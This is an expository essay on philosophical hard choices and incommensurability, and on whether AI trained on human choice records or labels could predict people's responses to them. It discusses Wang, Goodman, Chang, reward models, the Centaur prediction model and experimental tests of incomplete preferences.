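# Can behavioural and human-labelled data train AI to replicate human responses to hard choices?

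## Hard choices and the claim that AI could learn our responses to them

Philosophers call a choice between two options hard when neither option is better and the two are not equally good, even if the chooser knows the facts. They have argued for half a century about whether such choices exist and what makes them hard. The question now matters to AI developers too, because an AI system may have to trade safety against speed in a car, or cost against risk in a hospital. Engineers often train such systems on records of what people chose or how people judged a case. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) grants that enough good data of this sort could in principle train an AI to respond to hard choices as people do, but doubts that anyone will manage it in practice and sees moral and political objections to the way it would have to be done.

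### A student and a tourist

Much of this literature uses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's *Existentialism is a Humanism* (1946). During the war, a pupil asked Sartre for advice. His elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, his father leaned towards collaboration, and his mother lived alone with him and had no other consolation. He could go to England and join the Free French Forces, or stay and help his mother to live. Staying was sure to have an effect, but only on one person. Joining the Free French would serve a far larger end but might achieve nothing, because he could be stuck indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office.

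Sartre found that none of the available advice settled the student's choice. The Christian command to love one's neighbour does not determine whether he owed more to his mother or to his comrades. Kant's ethics forbids treating people merely as means, and either choice risked doing that to someone. The student then proposed to go by the strength of his feelings. Sartre objected that the student could know he loved his mother enough to stay only by having stayed. On that view, neither the student nor an observer could have measured his love before he acted, because its strength was not yet settled.

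Wang compares this case with a much less serious one, in which a tourist must choose between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. The tourist finds neither trip better, but does not find them equal either. Very little is at stake, and Wang thinks a coin toss would be entirely appropriate, whereas it would seem unfitting for Sartre's student. So a choice can be hard without being momentous. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a big choice, such as marrying the person one loves, need not be hard.

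### Completeness and the small improvement test

Standard decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, does not allow for either case. One of its axioms, Completeness, holds that for any two options A and B, either A is better, or B is better, or the two are equal. Length works this way, since one of two sticks is longer or they are the same length. Wang calls two options *incommensurable* when neither is better than or preferred to the other but they are not equal. A single incommensurable pair violates Completeness.

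But why believe that such pairs exist? A tourist who cannot rank Lisbon and Barcelona might simply regard them as equal. Philosophers use the small improvement test to separate the two possibilities. Let A be the trip to Lisbon, B the trip to Barcelona, and A+ the same trip to Lisbon with free breakfasts. Suppose the tourist makes three judgements:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
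3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equal, anything better than A would also be better than B, by the principle of transitivity. A+ is better than A, so it would have to be better than B, which contradicts the third judgement. So if the tourist stands by all three judgements, A and B cannot be equal. By the first judgement, neither is better, so they are incommensurable.

We get the same result if we try to score the trips so that better trips always have higher scores and equally good trips have the same score. The first judgement requires A and B to have the same score. The second requires A+ to score above A, and therefore above B, but the third rules that out, so no set of scores fits all three judgements.

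Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, makes the argument using a slightly different principle, that equal items can replace each other in any comparison, and she adds two conditions. The improvement must be relevant to what is being compared. If the question is which dessert tastes better, adding a dollar to one of them is not a relevant improvement. The improvement must also be big enough for the chooser to notice. If one dollop of cream makes no clear difference to a slice of pie, she suggests adding a second and some cinnamon.

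The test depends on the size of the improvement. Suppose a chooser has an exact score for every option but cannot detect differences smaller than one point. Let A score 5, B score 5.6 and A+ score 6.2. The chooser notices that A+ is better than A, by 1.2 points, but cannot separate B from either of them, even though all three options are commensurable. Only an improvement of more than two points would rule out this explanation. The test is therefore most convincing when A+ is plainly better than A and the chooser still has no preference between A+ and B. The improvement can also be too large, since a free flight and a free hotel would presumably settle the choice in favour of Lisbon.

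The argument predates its name. In 1954, Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, used related premises in a behavioural test to distinguish preference from indifference, but he did not conclude that anything was incomparable. The best-known version comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who in 1986 compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist and observed that a slightly better legal career need not be better than the musical one.

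Options can serve different ends and still be commensurable. In Wang's example, one shopper may be indifferent between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges, while another finds the same bundles incommensurable. Apples and oranges differ in kind for both shoppers, but a small improvement, such as a slightly riper orange, would tip the balance only for the first.

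These authors use "incommensurable" in different ways. Chang calls options incommensurable when no common unit measures them, and in her sense a choice between incommensurable options can be easy. For example, no unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime achievement, but the achievement is obviously better. Raz treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh use "incommensurable" much as Wang does.

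### Hard when the facts are in

Many choices are hard only because we lack information. A doctor may not know whether a treatment will help a patient, for example, but there is an answer. Goodman contrasts this with the question of how best to share out scarce medical resources in a pandemic, where it is unclear whether there is a right answer. He suggests asking whether a choice would still be hard if we knew everything relevant to it, including what matters and how much. If it would, its difficulty does not come from ignorance.

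Sartre's student is an awkward example for this purpose because his story is full of uncertainty. He did not know, for instance, whether he would ever reach a battlefield. Wang therefore supposes that the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. Wang's intuition is that the student would still find neither option better, because his difficulty lies in weighing two very different values against each other. Wang calls this kind of hardness axiological, meaning that it comes from the values, and distinguishes it from epistemic hardness, which comes from the chooser's lack of knowledge.

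In a cleaner case from Chang, you have tasted a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. Neither tastes better, and this remains true after you improve the pie by adding whipped cream. It is hard to see what you could be ignorant of, since your own verdict is about the best evidence there is of how things taste to you.

The dessert example is persuasive because of that authority, which people rarely have over careers or wars. For those choices, Chang relies on a weaker argument. She argues that people can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better and that the two are not equal. She also argues that once we find that ignorance isn't what makes some choices hard, we may infer the same about others. This presumption is reasonable, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the student simply failed to work out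 the answer.

### Four explanations

Philosophers who accept that people make these judgements disagree about what lies behind them.

Chang explains hard choices by *parity*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She holds that the options are comparable, because they are on a par. Two options on a par differ in value, and the difference has a size but favours neither option.

John Broome explains hard choices by vagueness. "Better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and in such a case it is neither true nor false that Lisbon is the better trip. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, finds the main premise of Broome's argument dubious. But the small improvement test does not refute Broome's view either. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the test does not distinguish incomparability from vagueness, and Chang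 agrees that she needs a separate argument against vagueness.

Epistemicists believe that in a hard choice, either one option is better or the two are exactly equal, but we cannot find out which. Wang describes this as a minority position and rejects it without argument.

Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz define incommensurability by what a person may reasonably prefer. Two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. Wang finds this model particularly useful and later bases the design of an AI agent on it.

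The dispute affects what an AI would be learning. Suppose a respondent reports that neither trip is better and that they are not equal. This report can be true if Chang is right, but if the epistemicists are right, the respondent is mistaken, and a system that learned to give the same answer would have learned a human limitation. On Hájek and Rabinowicz's account, someone who firmly prefers Lisbon makes no error even though the trips are incommensurable, so a person can face incommensurable options and report no difficulty.

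### Identifying and resolving

Wang credits people with two capacities. They can *identify* a hard choice, distinguishing incommensurable options from equal ones and from cases where they have a clear preference. In many cases they can also *resolve* one, which means coming to prefer an option through deliberation, with no earlier preference and no new information. If a student tosses a coin and packs for England, he has picked an option but still prefers neither. He resolves the choice if he thinks it over and comes to care more about the fight, and Wang would add that he has then partly remade himself. Chang also believes that people can do this, and explains it by an act of commitment.

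Chang and Wang disagree about tossing a coin to make a hard choice. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, holds that the relation between the options never by itself permits a coin toss, however small the stakes. Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona.

Wang's main thesis is that current AI agents, which are optimisers, have neither capacity. Many combine their objectives into a single score. This presupposes Completeness, so they can only find one option better or the two equal. Others list the options that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another, and that list can include both incommensurable and equal options.

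Large language models need separate treatment because they are built to predict the next piece of a text, not to weigh a tourist's money against their love of architecture. When prompted about Lisbon and Barcelona, a model may well generate text calling the choice hard. That doesn't settle whether, with the right training, it could accurately predict which choices people regard as incommensurable, which as ties and which they find easy.

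### How a system learns from people

Engineers could train AI on two kinds of data. *Behavioural data* record what people did, such as which trip they booked, how long they hesitated or which offer they let lapse. *Human-labelled data* are the answers people gave when asked to judge or classify a case, such as "Lisbon is better", "they are equal" or "I cannot decide".

The most direct way to use labels is supervised learning. As Goodman describes it in general terms, a model maps inputs to outputs, a function measures how far those outputs are from the recorded ones, and each round of training adjusts the model to reduce that error. Engineers call this *supervised fine-tuning* when they apply it to a language model already trained on a large body of text. They assemble examples that each pair an input, such as a description of the student's situation, with the answer they want. The model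 assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training raises the probability of the answer in the example. After enough examples, the model should give similar answers in new situations.

Comparisons call for another method. Here each record consists of two options and the one somebody chose, and engineers use it to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives every option a single number. They need a rule connecting those numbers to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

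P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. If one option's reward is one point higher, its probability is about 73 per cent, and if it is two points higher, about 88 per cent. Fitting works backwards from recorded choices to rewards. If 70 of 100 tourists chose Lisbon over Barcelona, the best-fitting reward for Lisbon is about 0.85 points higher than Barcelona's. Engineers can then train an AI agent or a language model to produce whatever earns a high reward. Goodman notes that a closely related method treats people as "noisily rational", meaning that they tend to choose what has more utility for them, with some random slips.

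### What Wang grants and what Wang doubts

Wang raises the claim while discussing alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Much of that work relies on preference data, and Wang objects that such data cannot show what people value where they have no preference to record. Wang nevertheless accepts that engineers with enough good behavioural and human-labelled data could, in principle, train an AI to reproduce how people respond to hard choices.

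Wang's concession covers behavioural and human-labelled data together. Wang denies earlier that choice behaviour alone could clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty, so the AI would have to rely heavily on the labels. Even if it labelled hard choices correctly, it would be predicting common patterns in human behaviour, which Wang regards as very different, normatively, from deliberating about how the options compare.

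Wang argues briefly, and without experiments, that there are three obstacles. Behavioural data rarely distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones, or from options the chooser was merely uncertain about.

Asking people directly is difficult because incommensurability is not a common concept. A survey could offer "incommensurable" as an answer alongside "equal", but respondents would have to reliably tell incommensurability from indifference and from being unsure. Wang thinks this takes rigorous conceptual work, and that teaching a whole population to do it is hardly feasible.

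The remaining possibility is to collect labels from the few people who do have the concept. Wang objects on political grounds that a small group of elite experts would not represent everyone else, and that a system trained on their answers would lack democratic legitimacy.

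## What replicating a human response means, and why it is possible in principle

Wang concedes that an AI could in principle replicate human responses to hard choices, but whether it can depends on which kind of response the model is supposed to reproduce. A tourist who books a trip to Lisbon has responded to the choice, and so has one who says in a survey that she cannot decide. A model might accurately predict the bookings of a thousand tourists but be unable to predict what any of them would say about the choice.

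### Four targets, from booking rates to deliberation

The easiest target is how often people choose each option. If 70 of 100 tourists book Lisbon over another city, a model succeeds if it gives Lisbon a probability of about 70 per cent and does about as well on pairs of cities that were not in its training data. It need not capture why anyone chose Lisbon. Some of the 70 may have preferred it and others may have tossed a coin, and the same figure could come from a population in which nobody found the choice hard.

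It is harder to predict whether people will call the choice hard. Suppose a survey offers four answers: Lisbon is better, Barcelona is better, they are equal, or neither is better and they are not equal. The model succeeds if it predicts the share of each answer on new pairs, and it is most important that it distinguishes the last two. The small improvement test provides a check. If the hotel in Lisbon adds free breakfasts, the model should predict when respondents will still answer "neither" and when they will answer "Lisbon is better". A model that classified every evenly split choice as hard would fail, because people also split evenly when they consider the options equal, and when half of them firmly prefer each option.

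A model could do all this and still predict any particular person's answers poorly. If 40 per cent of young men in the position of Sartre's student would have called his choice hard, the model might still be unable to tell whether he was one of them. To predict individuals' answers better than it would by giving everyone the group's average, it needs information about each person, such as earlier answers to similar questions.

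The most demanding target is how a person deliberates and changes. If the student has no preference on Monday, thinks about it all week and cares more about the fight by Friday, the model would have to produce a similar course of deliberation. That includes what he dwells on, when a preference forms (if one does) and what would have happened if his mother had fallen ill on Wednesday. Matching the final choice is not enough, since a coin toss could do that. The model need not resolve anything itself, just as a novelist can follow a character through a decision without making it.

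Wang's concession is clearest about people in general. In discussing labelling, Wang considers whether a language model could accurately predict if humans *tend* to view two options as incommensurable. One can accept that it could and still doubt that any amount of data would reproduce the student's week.

### The argument for possibility

Wang states the concession without arguing for it, but machine learning supplies an argument. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, describe the prediction of choices as the learning of a function. The input is a description of a choice problem, and the output is the probability that people from a given population will choose each option. Researchers train the model on recorded choices and then test it on problems it has not seen. The output could just as well be the probability of each of the four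 survey answers. The argument then has four premises:

1. People's responses depend, at least statistically, on facts that engineers can give the model as inputs.
2. The training data record the response that the model has to predict.
3. The recorded cases are varied enough to cover those on which people will later use the model.
4. The model is flexible enough to represent how responses vary with the inputs, and training finds a version that does.

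If all four are true, then as the data grow, the model's predictions approach the actual probability of each response given the inputs. The argument requires only a pattern in what people do and say, and that pattern may be as clear in hard choices as in easy ones. It does not assume that Lisbon and Barcelona have scores, or that anyone's preferences satisfy Completeness.

Goodman gives a reason to doubt that responses depend on anything engineers could write down beforehand. He argues that a rational person's preferences may not be fully determined until she chooses, and that the reasons she creates for herself do not show in her behaviour. He cites the behavioural scientists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who reported that people often construct their preferences while answering a question. For example, people asked to choose between two options give systematically different answers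 from people asked to put a price on each.

Even so, a choice can be predictable when the chooser's reasons favour neither option. If most tourists who cannot decide end up taking the cheaper trip, a model can learn that they do. But the finding about prices means that engineers must include the form of the question among the inputs, because a model that predicts what people choose may be wrong about what they would pay. Predicting one person's response is harder. The student's answer might depend on a conversation that morning or a memory of his brother, and no dataset will contain either. A model can still make predictions without those facts, but they will be averages over students who differ in ways it cannot detect.

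Records are plentiful for some targets and almost absent for others. Travel companies have millions of bookings, but a booking never records the judgement that neither option is better and they are not equal. More bookings would not help, because a model cannot learn to predict an answer that nobody had the chance to give. Deliberation is the least recorded target. To record it, researchers would have to question people repeatedly over days of thinking, and the questions might change what people thought.

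Covering enough cases is a more ordinary problem. According to Reichman and colleagues, experiments on decision making typically include no more than a few dozen choice problems, but neural networks typically need thousands of data points to improve on theoretical models. Researchers who can collect 10,000 answers might put 100 problems to 100 people each, or 1,000 problems to ten people each. With 100 answers per problem, the standard error of a 70 per cent rate is under five percentage points. With ten, it is about 14 points, so a 70 per cent rate is barely distinguishable from an even split. Reichman and colleagues call the best balance between the number of problems and the number of answers to each an open question.

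They also discuss active learning, in which researchers use the model's performance to choose which problem to ask about next. One method is to pick problems where the model gives each option a probability of about one half. This would probably find many hard choices, along with ties and questions on which people disagree. But Reichman and colleagues warn that it can produce a skewed sample, and a model trained mostly on close calls might misjudge how common they are. It also wouldn't produce many real choices like the student's. Few people ever face one, so researchers would have to rely on what people say they would do.

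The least worrying premise is that the learner is flexible enough. Reichman and colleagues report that networks much smaller than those used for images or text can predict choices better than theoretical models do. One such network, from 2021, had two hidden layers and 32 neurons. But while a few numbers can describe a gamble, the student's predicament takes a page of prose, so engineers would presumably start from a language model.

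A flexible model can also predict people's answers accurately without revealing much about how they reached them. Reichman and colleagues consider predicting whether someone will choose a car from a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it is electric, whether it is white and whether it costs less than 1,000 euros. A simple rule gives each feature a weight of 0 or 1 and predicts a purchase if the total reaches some threshold. The weights show which features matter, but finding them is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. If the weights can be any real numbers, efficient methods exist and the predictions can be as accurate as desired, but the weights may no longer be easy to interpret.

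### Why human inconsistency limits accuracy

Even a perfect model would often be wrong about individual answers, because people do not always respond to the same question in the same way. Reichman and colleagues note that human decisions have a random component that deterministic rules cannot model. Let p be the probability that someone chooses Lisbon, given everything in the model's input. The model does best by predicting the more likely choice, which will be right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. No predictor with that input can be right more than 70 per cent of the time on average if p is 0.7, or more than 50 per cent if p is 0.5.

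Researchers usually let the model state a probability and then measure its error by the *negative log-likelihood*. This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did, so lower is better. If the true probability is p and the model states q, its average error is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The error is smallest when q equals p, but it reaches zero only if the person is completely predictable. The minimum is about 0.61 for p = 0.7 and about 0.69 for p = 0.5. A model that predicts 50 per cent for every question also has an error of about 0.69. It therefore does as well as a perfect model on choices that split evenly, and the two can be told apart only by including questions on which people lean one way.

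The highest accuracy a model can reach depends on its inputs. Suppose again that 70 of 100 tourists choose Lisbon. Perhaps 70 of them would always choose Lisbon and the other 30 never would. A model that also had their earlier choices could then be right nearly every time. Or each of the 100 may choose Lisbon on 70 per cent of occasions, in which case knowing who is choosing does not help. Researchers can tell which explanation is right by asking the same people again.

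One might expect a model to match a person's answers at best as often as the person repeats them, but it can do better. If someone chooses Lisbon with probability 0.7 on each of two independent occasions, the two choices agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent. A model that always predicts Lisbon is right 70 per cent of the time. (Real people may remember what they said before, which makes them look more consistent than they are.)

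People might call a choice hard much more consistently than they choose. A tourist deciding between two trips might book Lisbon half the time, yet say every time that neither trip is better and that they are not equal. Her label would be easy to predict even though nobody could predict her bookings better than chance. Labels are the more demanding target because of the data and distinctions they require, but a model that has both might well predict labels more accurately than bookings.

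### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman thinks the obstacle lies in machine learning itself. He argues that all machine learning requires an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number. That number measures error in supervised learning and reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions. Goodman connects this with the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "reward hypothesis" that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected total of some numerical reward.

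But given any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal. If Chang is right that some options are on a par, numbers cannot represent how those options compare. Goodman concludes that hard choices are beyond AI for philosophical reasons, not merely technical ones. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, described the company's aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Goodman thinks we can know in advance that this will not work for problems involving hard choices.

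This argument is flawed because the two numbers measure different things. Supervised learning uses its number to rank versions of the model by how well they predict, not to rank trips. Suppose a respondent answered that neither trip is better and they are not equal. If the model gave that answer a probability of 10 per cent, its error is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If training raises the probability to 80 per cent, the error falls to about 0.22, and neither calculation assigns a value to Lisbon or Barcelona.

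A model of this kind can even reproduce the pattern in the small improvement test. It can output "neither" for Lisbon against Barcelona, "better" for Lisbon with breakfasts against plain Lisbon, and "neither" again for Lisbon with breakfasts against Barcelona. No set of scores for the three trips fits all three answers, but the model can give them because it takes a pair of trips as input and returns a probability for each of the four possible answers, without scoring each trip separately. A Bradley–Terry reward model is more constrained because it must give each trip a number before it can compare any of them.

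So a scalar objective does not prevent a model from learning to output "neither". Goodman's argument still has force against algorithms meant to optimise somebody's utility, for instance by recommending the best alternative. He treats objective functions and utility functions as interchangeable, and in these algorithms they do coincide, so the algorithm has to rank the trips. He also concludes that AI cannot *resolve* hard choices, but a model can label them accurately without resolving any.

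Someone also has to choose the measure of error. Negative log-likelihood depends only on the probability the model gave to the recorded answer. If a respondent said "neither", a model that confidently predicted "equal" scores no worse than one that was just as confident about "Barcelona is better". Someone who wanted to know which choices are hard might consider the first mistake more or less serious than the second. They could weight the errors accordingly, but would have to decide by how much.

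Goodman argues that design decisions can themselves be hard choices. His example is an algorithm for recommending job candidates that is supposed to treat men and women fairly. He cites a survey that lists more than 21 definitions of fairness in machine learning, and a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three attractive fairness conditions generally cannot all be met at once. Someone must commit to one definition before the algorithm can satisfy it. Similarly, the designer of a model of hard choices must commit to a definition of what counts as an accurate prediction.

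### How an optimiser can miss what a predictor labels

The same distinction explains how Wang can say both that optimising agents cannot identify hard choices and that a predictor could, in theory, label them. Suppose a program books holidays for a tourist by scoring each trip on price and architecture. Its verdict is limited to what those scores allow, and Wang's claim about optimisers concerns programs like this one. A predictor estimates what tourists would say about the trips, and it need not have any objectives about price or architecture. Wang says that language models, for example, do not themselves have the objective of eating nice seafood or saving money in Lisbon.

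But an engineer could connect the two systems so that the booking program checks the predictor's output and stops whenever it is "neither, and not equal". If the predictor were accurate, the combined system would distinguish hard choices from ties and clear preferences, which is how Wang defines identifying them. Wang would presumably reply that predicting human patterns is still not deliberating. This is a fair distinction, but it makes the claim about optimisers narrower than it first appears. An optimiser cannot identify a choice as hard from its own scores, but it might receive a correct label from the predictor saying that people find the choice hard. That may be enough for a hospital that wants its software to pass hard choices to a doctor. The label is less trustworthy for kinds of cases that no respondent has considered, because the predictor can only extrapolate to them.

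### Centaur and its critics

The strongest evidence that a model can predict human choices on a large scale comes from Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in July 2025. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on a dataset called Psych-101. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the dataset contains over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments. The team standardised the data so that a language model could process it. A typical record gives the task instructions and then describes, trial by trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened.

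According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique of the model, Centaur predicted participants' responses better in 159 of the 160 experiments than existing cognitive models, the specialised formulas that psychologists have built for particular tasks. Liu and Ding (2025) acknowledge in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that its performance also generalised to unseen tasks and to participants whose data had been kept out of training. This supports the premises about sampling and flexibility, at least for choices in laboratory experiments.

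Liu and Ding suspected that Centaur was exploiting statistical shortcuts, so they altered its input on the four tasks where it best matched human behaviour. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the sequence of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted participants' choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when given only the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial cues, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

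The misleading order is the least convincing of these tests. The record still described participants pressing other keys, and a good predictor would treat that as evidence that they were not obeying the order. Liu and Ding found that Centaur did significantly better with the original text, so it was using some of what the text described. They do not think the result invalidates the general approach. But the shortcut matters a good deal for hard choices. A tendency to repeat the last key press helps predict choices over dozens of trials, but Sartre's student made his choice once, and a model would have only the description of his situation.

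Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), another group of critics, tested Centaur with no human choices to follow. Their paper, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguishes between predicting a person's next choice, given all the earlier ones, and generating a whole series of choices from scratch. If someone presses the left key 55 times and then the right key 45 times, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 presses, missing only the switch. But if the rule is used to generate a series, it never switches keys.

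Namazova and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Centaur. In one task, two options paid out with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and after 50 trials the probabilities swapped. Centaur predicted the next choice better than the Llama model it came from, but when it generated its own choices, it adapted to the swap less well than a simulated standard learning model, and in some runs it kept choosing the same option. This comparison did not use real participants' choices. In a second task, people explore more when they have six free choices ahead than when they have one. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but its own choices did not show this effect.

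The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. Participants must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and adjust when it changes without warning. The specialised model was better than Centaur at predicting people's behaviour and at generating similar behaviour. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning the correct one.

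The moments when people resolve a hard choice may be rare compared with the moments when nothing changes. A model of deliberation could then have an excellent average score and still miss nearly every change.

Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as heading towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it offers no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system with cognition and one without it may look equivalent if researchers compare only their outputs. These are good objections to the claim that Centaur explains human thought, but they do not show that its predictions are wrong. Namazova and colleagues point out that AlphaFold is useful for predicting protein structures even though it does not model how proteins physically fold.

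A more serious limitation is that hard choices are probably a very small part of the 160 experiments in Psych-101. Liu and Ding, and Namazova and colleagues, used seven tasks between them, and in all seven some responses are correct or earn more than others. In one, participants learn which trees grow best in which garden and earn points for planting them. Such tasks are difficult because participants lack information, so they are not hard choices in the sense that matters here. Helmholtz Munich mentions risk-taking and moral dilemmas among the experiments, and some of those choices may have been incommensurable for some participants, but a record of which option someone picked would not show it. If hard choices are that rare, Centaur could handle every one of them badly with little effect on its overall score.

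## What a record of choices reveals about a hard choice

A travel company's records might show that a tourist booked Lisbon rather than Barcelona. Wang describes three ways the tourist could have made this choice. She may have preferred Lisbon from the start, found the trips incommensurable and picked Lisbon arbitrarily, or found the choice hard at first and then come to prefer Lisbon by deliberating. Wang argues that an AI trained on such bookings cannot reliably learn what the tourist values, because the record is the same in all three cases.

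Alternatively, she may have considered the trips equal. Or she may have thought one was better but had to guess which, perhaps because she had no idea what the weather would be like.

These differences matter for predicting what she will do next. A small discount on Barcelona would have changed her booking if she thought the trips equal, but might not have if she found them incommensurable. If she was guessing, a weather forecast could have helped her decide. Her booking is consistent with all five histories, and a million bookings by a million tourists would not be much more informative, since each adds a person whose history is just as unclear.

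### What further records could add

Suppose a researcher could ask the tourist to choose again every week. If she prefers Lisbon, she should choose it nearly every time. If she is only picking, she may choose Lisbon one week and Barcelona the next. But she may also stick with Lisbon out of habit, so a steady record does not prove that she has a preference. If she wavers and then settles, she might have resolved the choice, or she might have read a guidebook in the meantime.

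The researcher could then add free breakfasts to the Lisbon trip. If the trips were equal, the chooser should now take Lisbon nearly every time, but if they were incommensurable, she may keep wavering. This is the small improvement test applied to behaviour instead of judgements.

She could also have the option to postpone the choice for a small fee. Someone who considers the trips equal gains nothing by waiting. Someone who finds them incommensurable may pay for time to deliberate, but so may someone who lacks information and wants time to look it up.

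A researcher could also offer to settle the choice with a coin toss. A tourist with a clear preference should refuse. One who finds the trips equal should not mind, though she has no reason to pay for the toss. One who finds them incommensurable might welcome it too. But Sartre's student would probably reject it, and a researcher who saw only his refusal might conclude that he had a preference.

Finally, the researcher could time her decision. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. A slow decision may come from conflict, missing information, a near tie or an interruption, such as a phone call during the booking.

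The table shows what to expect from each record. In the last row, the researcher supplies all the facts that the tourist was missing.

| Record | She prefers Lisbon | Equal | Incommensurable | Uncertain which is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice repeated | Lisbon nearly every time | May vary | May vary | May vary |
| Free breakfasts added to Lisbon | Lisbon nearly every time | Lisbon nearly every time | May still vary | May still vary |
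| Postponement for a small fee | Does not pay | Does not pay | May pay, to deliberate | May pay, to find out more |
| A coin may decide | Refuses | Accepts, but would not pay for it | May accept if little is at stake | May accept, especially to spread a risk |
| Response time | Usually short | Short or long | Often long | Often long |
| Missing facts supplied | No change | No change | May still vary | Settles on one trip |

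A researcher can distinguish equality from incommensurability by improving one option, and perhaps by making it cost money to wait. Only the test in the last row lets the researcher distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty. This is a serious limitation because the facts are often unavailable outside a laboratory. For example, nobody could have told Sartre's student how much he would contribute to the war.

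But uncertainty does not always make people waver. If the tourist gave every kind of weather a probability and maximised expected value, she would rank the trips completely, and adding breakfast to one of them would break a tie. She would behave like someone facing incommensurable options only if she had no single probability in mind or her estimates kept changing.

### Savage's pony and bicycle

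The small improvement test has a well-known counterpart for choice frequencies, which the mathematical psychologists R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes credited in 1965 to Savage. In the example, a boy cannot decide between a pony and a bicycle. He would certainly take the bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one, but adding the bell barely helps him choose between the bicycle and the pony. Amos Tversky made the same point in 1972 about someone torn between trips to Paris and Rome who is offered an extra dollar with one of them.

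Suppose the boy chooses the pony over the plain bicycle half the time, and the bicycle with a bell over the plain one 99 times in 100. A Bradley–Terry model would have to give the pony and the plain bicycle the same score, and the bicycle with a bell a much higher one. It would then predict that he also chooses the bicycle with a bell over the pony 99 times in 100, though he might actually do so only 52 times.

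It is tempting to conclude that the boy has incomplete preferences. But a model in which he always has a complete ranking can produce almost the same frequencies. Let each option have a fixed value v, plus a random amount that changes with his mood. On some days he is keen on animals, and on others he would rather go cycling. He always takes whatever has the higher total. If the random amounts follow a normal distribution, then

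P(A over B) = Φ((v_A − v_B) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

Here σ is the size of the mood swings, ρ is the correlation between the swings for A and for B, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose σ is 1, the pony and the plain bicycle each have a value of 0, and the bicycle with a bell has a value of 0.1.

The boy's mood for ponies is unrelated to his mood for cycling, so ρ is 0 when he compares the pony with the bicycle that has a bell. The formula implies that he chooses the bicycle with probability Φ(0.07), or about 53 per cent. But any mood that makes one bicycle attractive makes the other attractive too. If ρ is 0.999 for the two bicycles, the probability that he chooses the one with the bell is Φ(2.24), or about 99 per cent.

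If the boy instead found the pony and the bicycle incommensurable and picked at random, the first figure would be 50 per cent rather than 53. A researcher would need about 2,500 choices to reduce the standard error to one percentage point, and even then a slight habit of picking things with bells might affect the result. The frequencies therefore show that a model with a single fixed score per option and the same noise in every comparison is wrong, but not that the boy lacks a preference when he chooses.

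Economists have developed several models of this kind. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, make the probability of a choice depend on both the utilities of the two options and how different the options are. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, treat options as collections of attributes and prove that their choice rule is essentially equivalent to maximising a utility that varies at random.

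The random amounts can also stand for firm differences between children, with the bell changing only a few children's minds. Asking each child again would test this version, as it would with the tourists. Moods are harder to rule out. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky problem repeatedly, and that researchers often treat this as evidence against stable and complete preferences. If moods explain the variation, it is evidence that preferences are unstable, but not that they are incomplete.

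### Paying to wait

Economists have therefore tried to give people a better option than picking. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) asked participants to choose between lotteries and sure amounts of money, but let them postpone the choice to a later session at a small cost. Some were willing to pay, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete".

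Paying to wait is good evidence that a person doesn't see the options as equal, since waiting has no value for someone who would be just as happy with either. It is weaker evidence that she finds them incommensurable. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this inference assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a liking for flexibility. She might also pay to wait because she expects her tastes to change.

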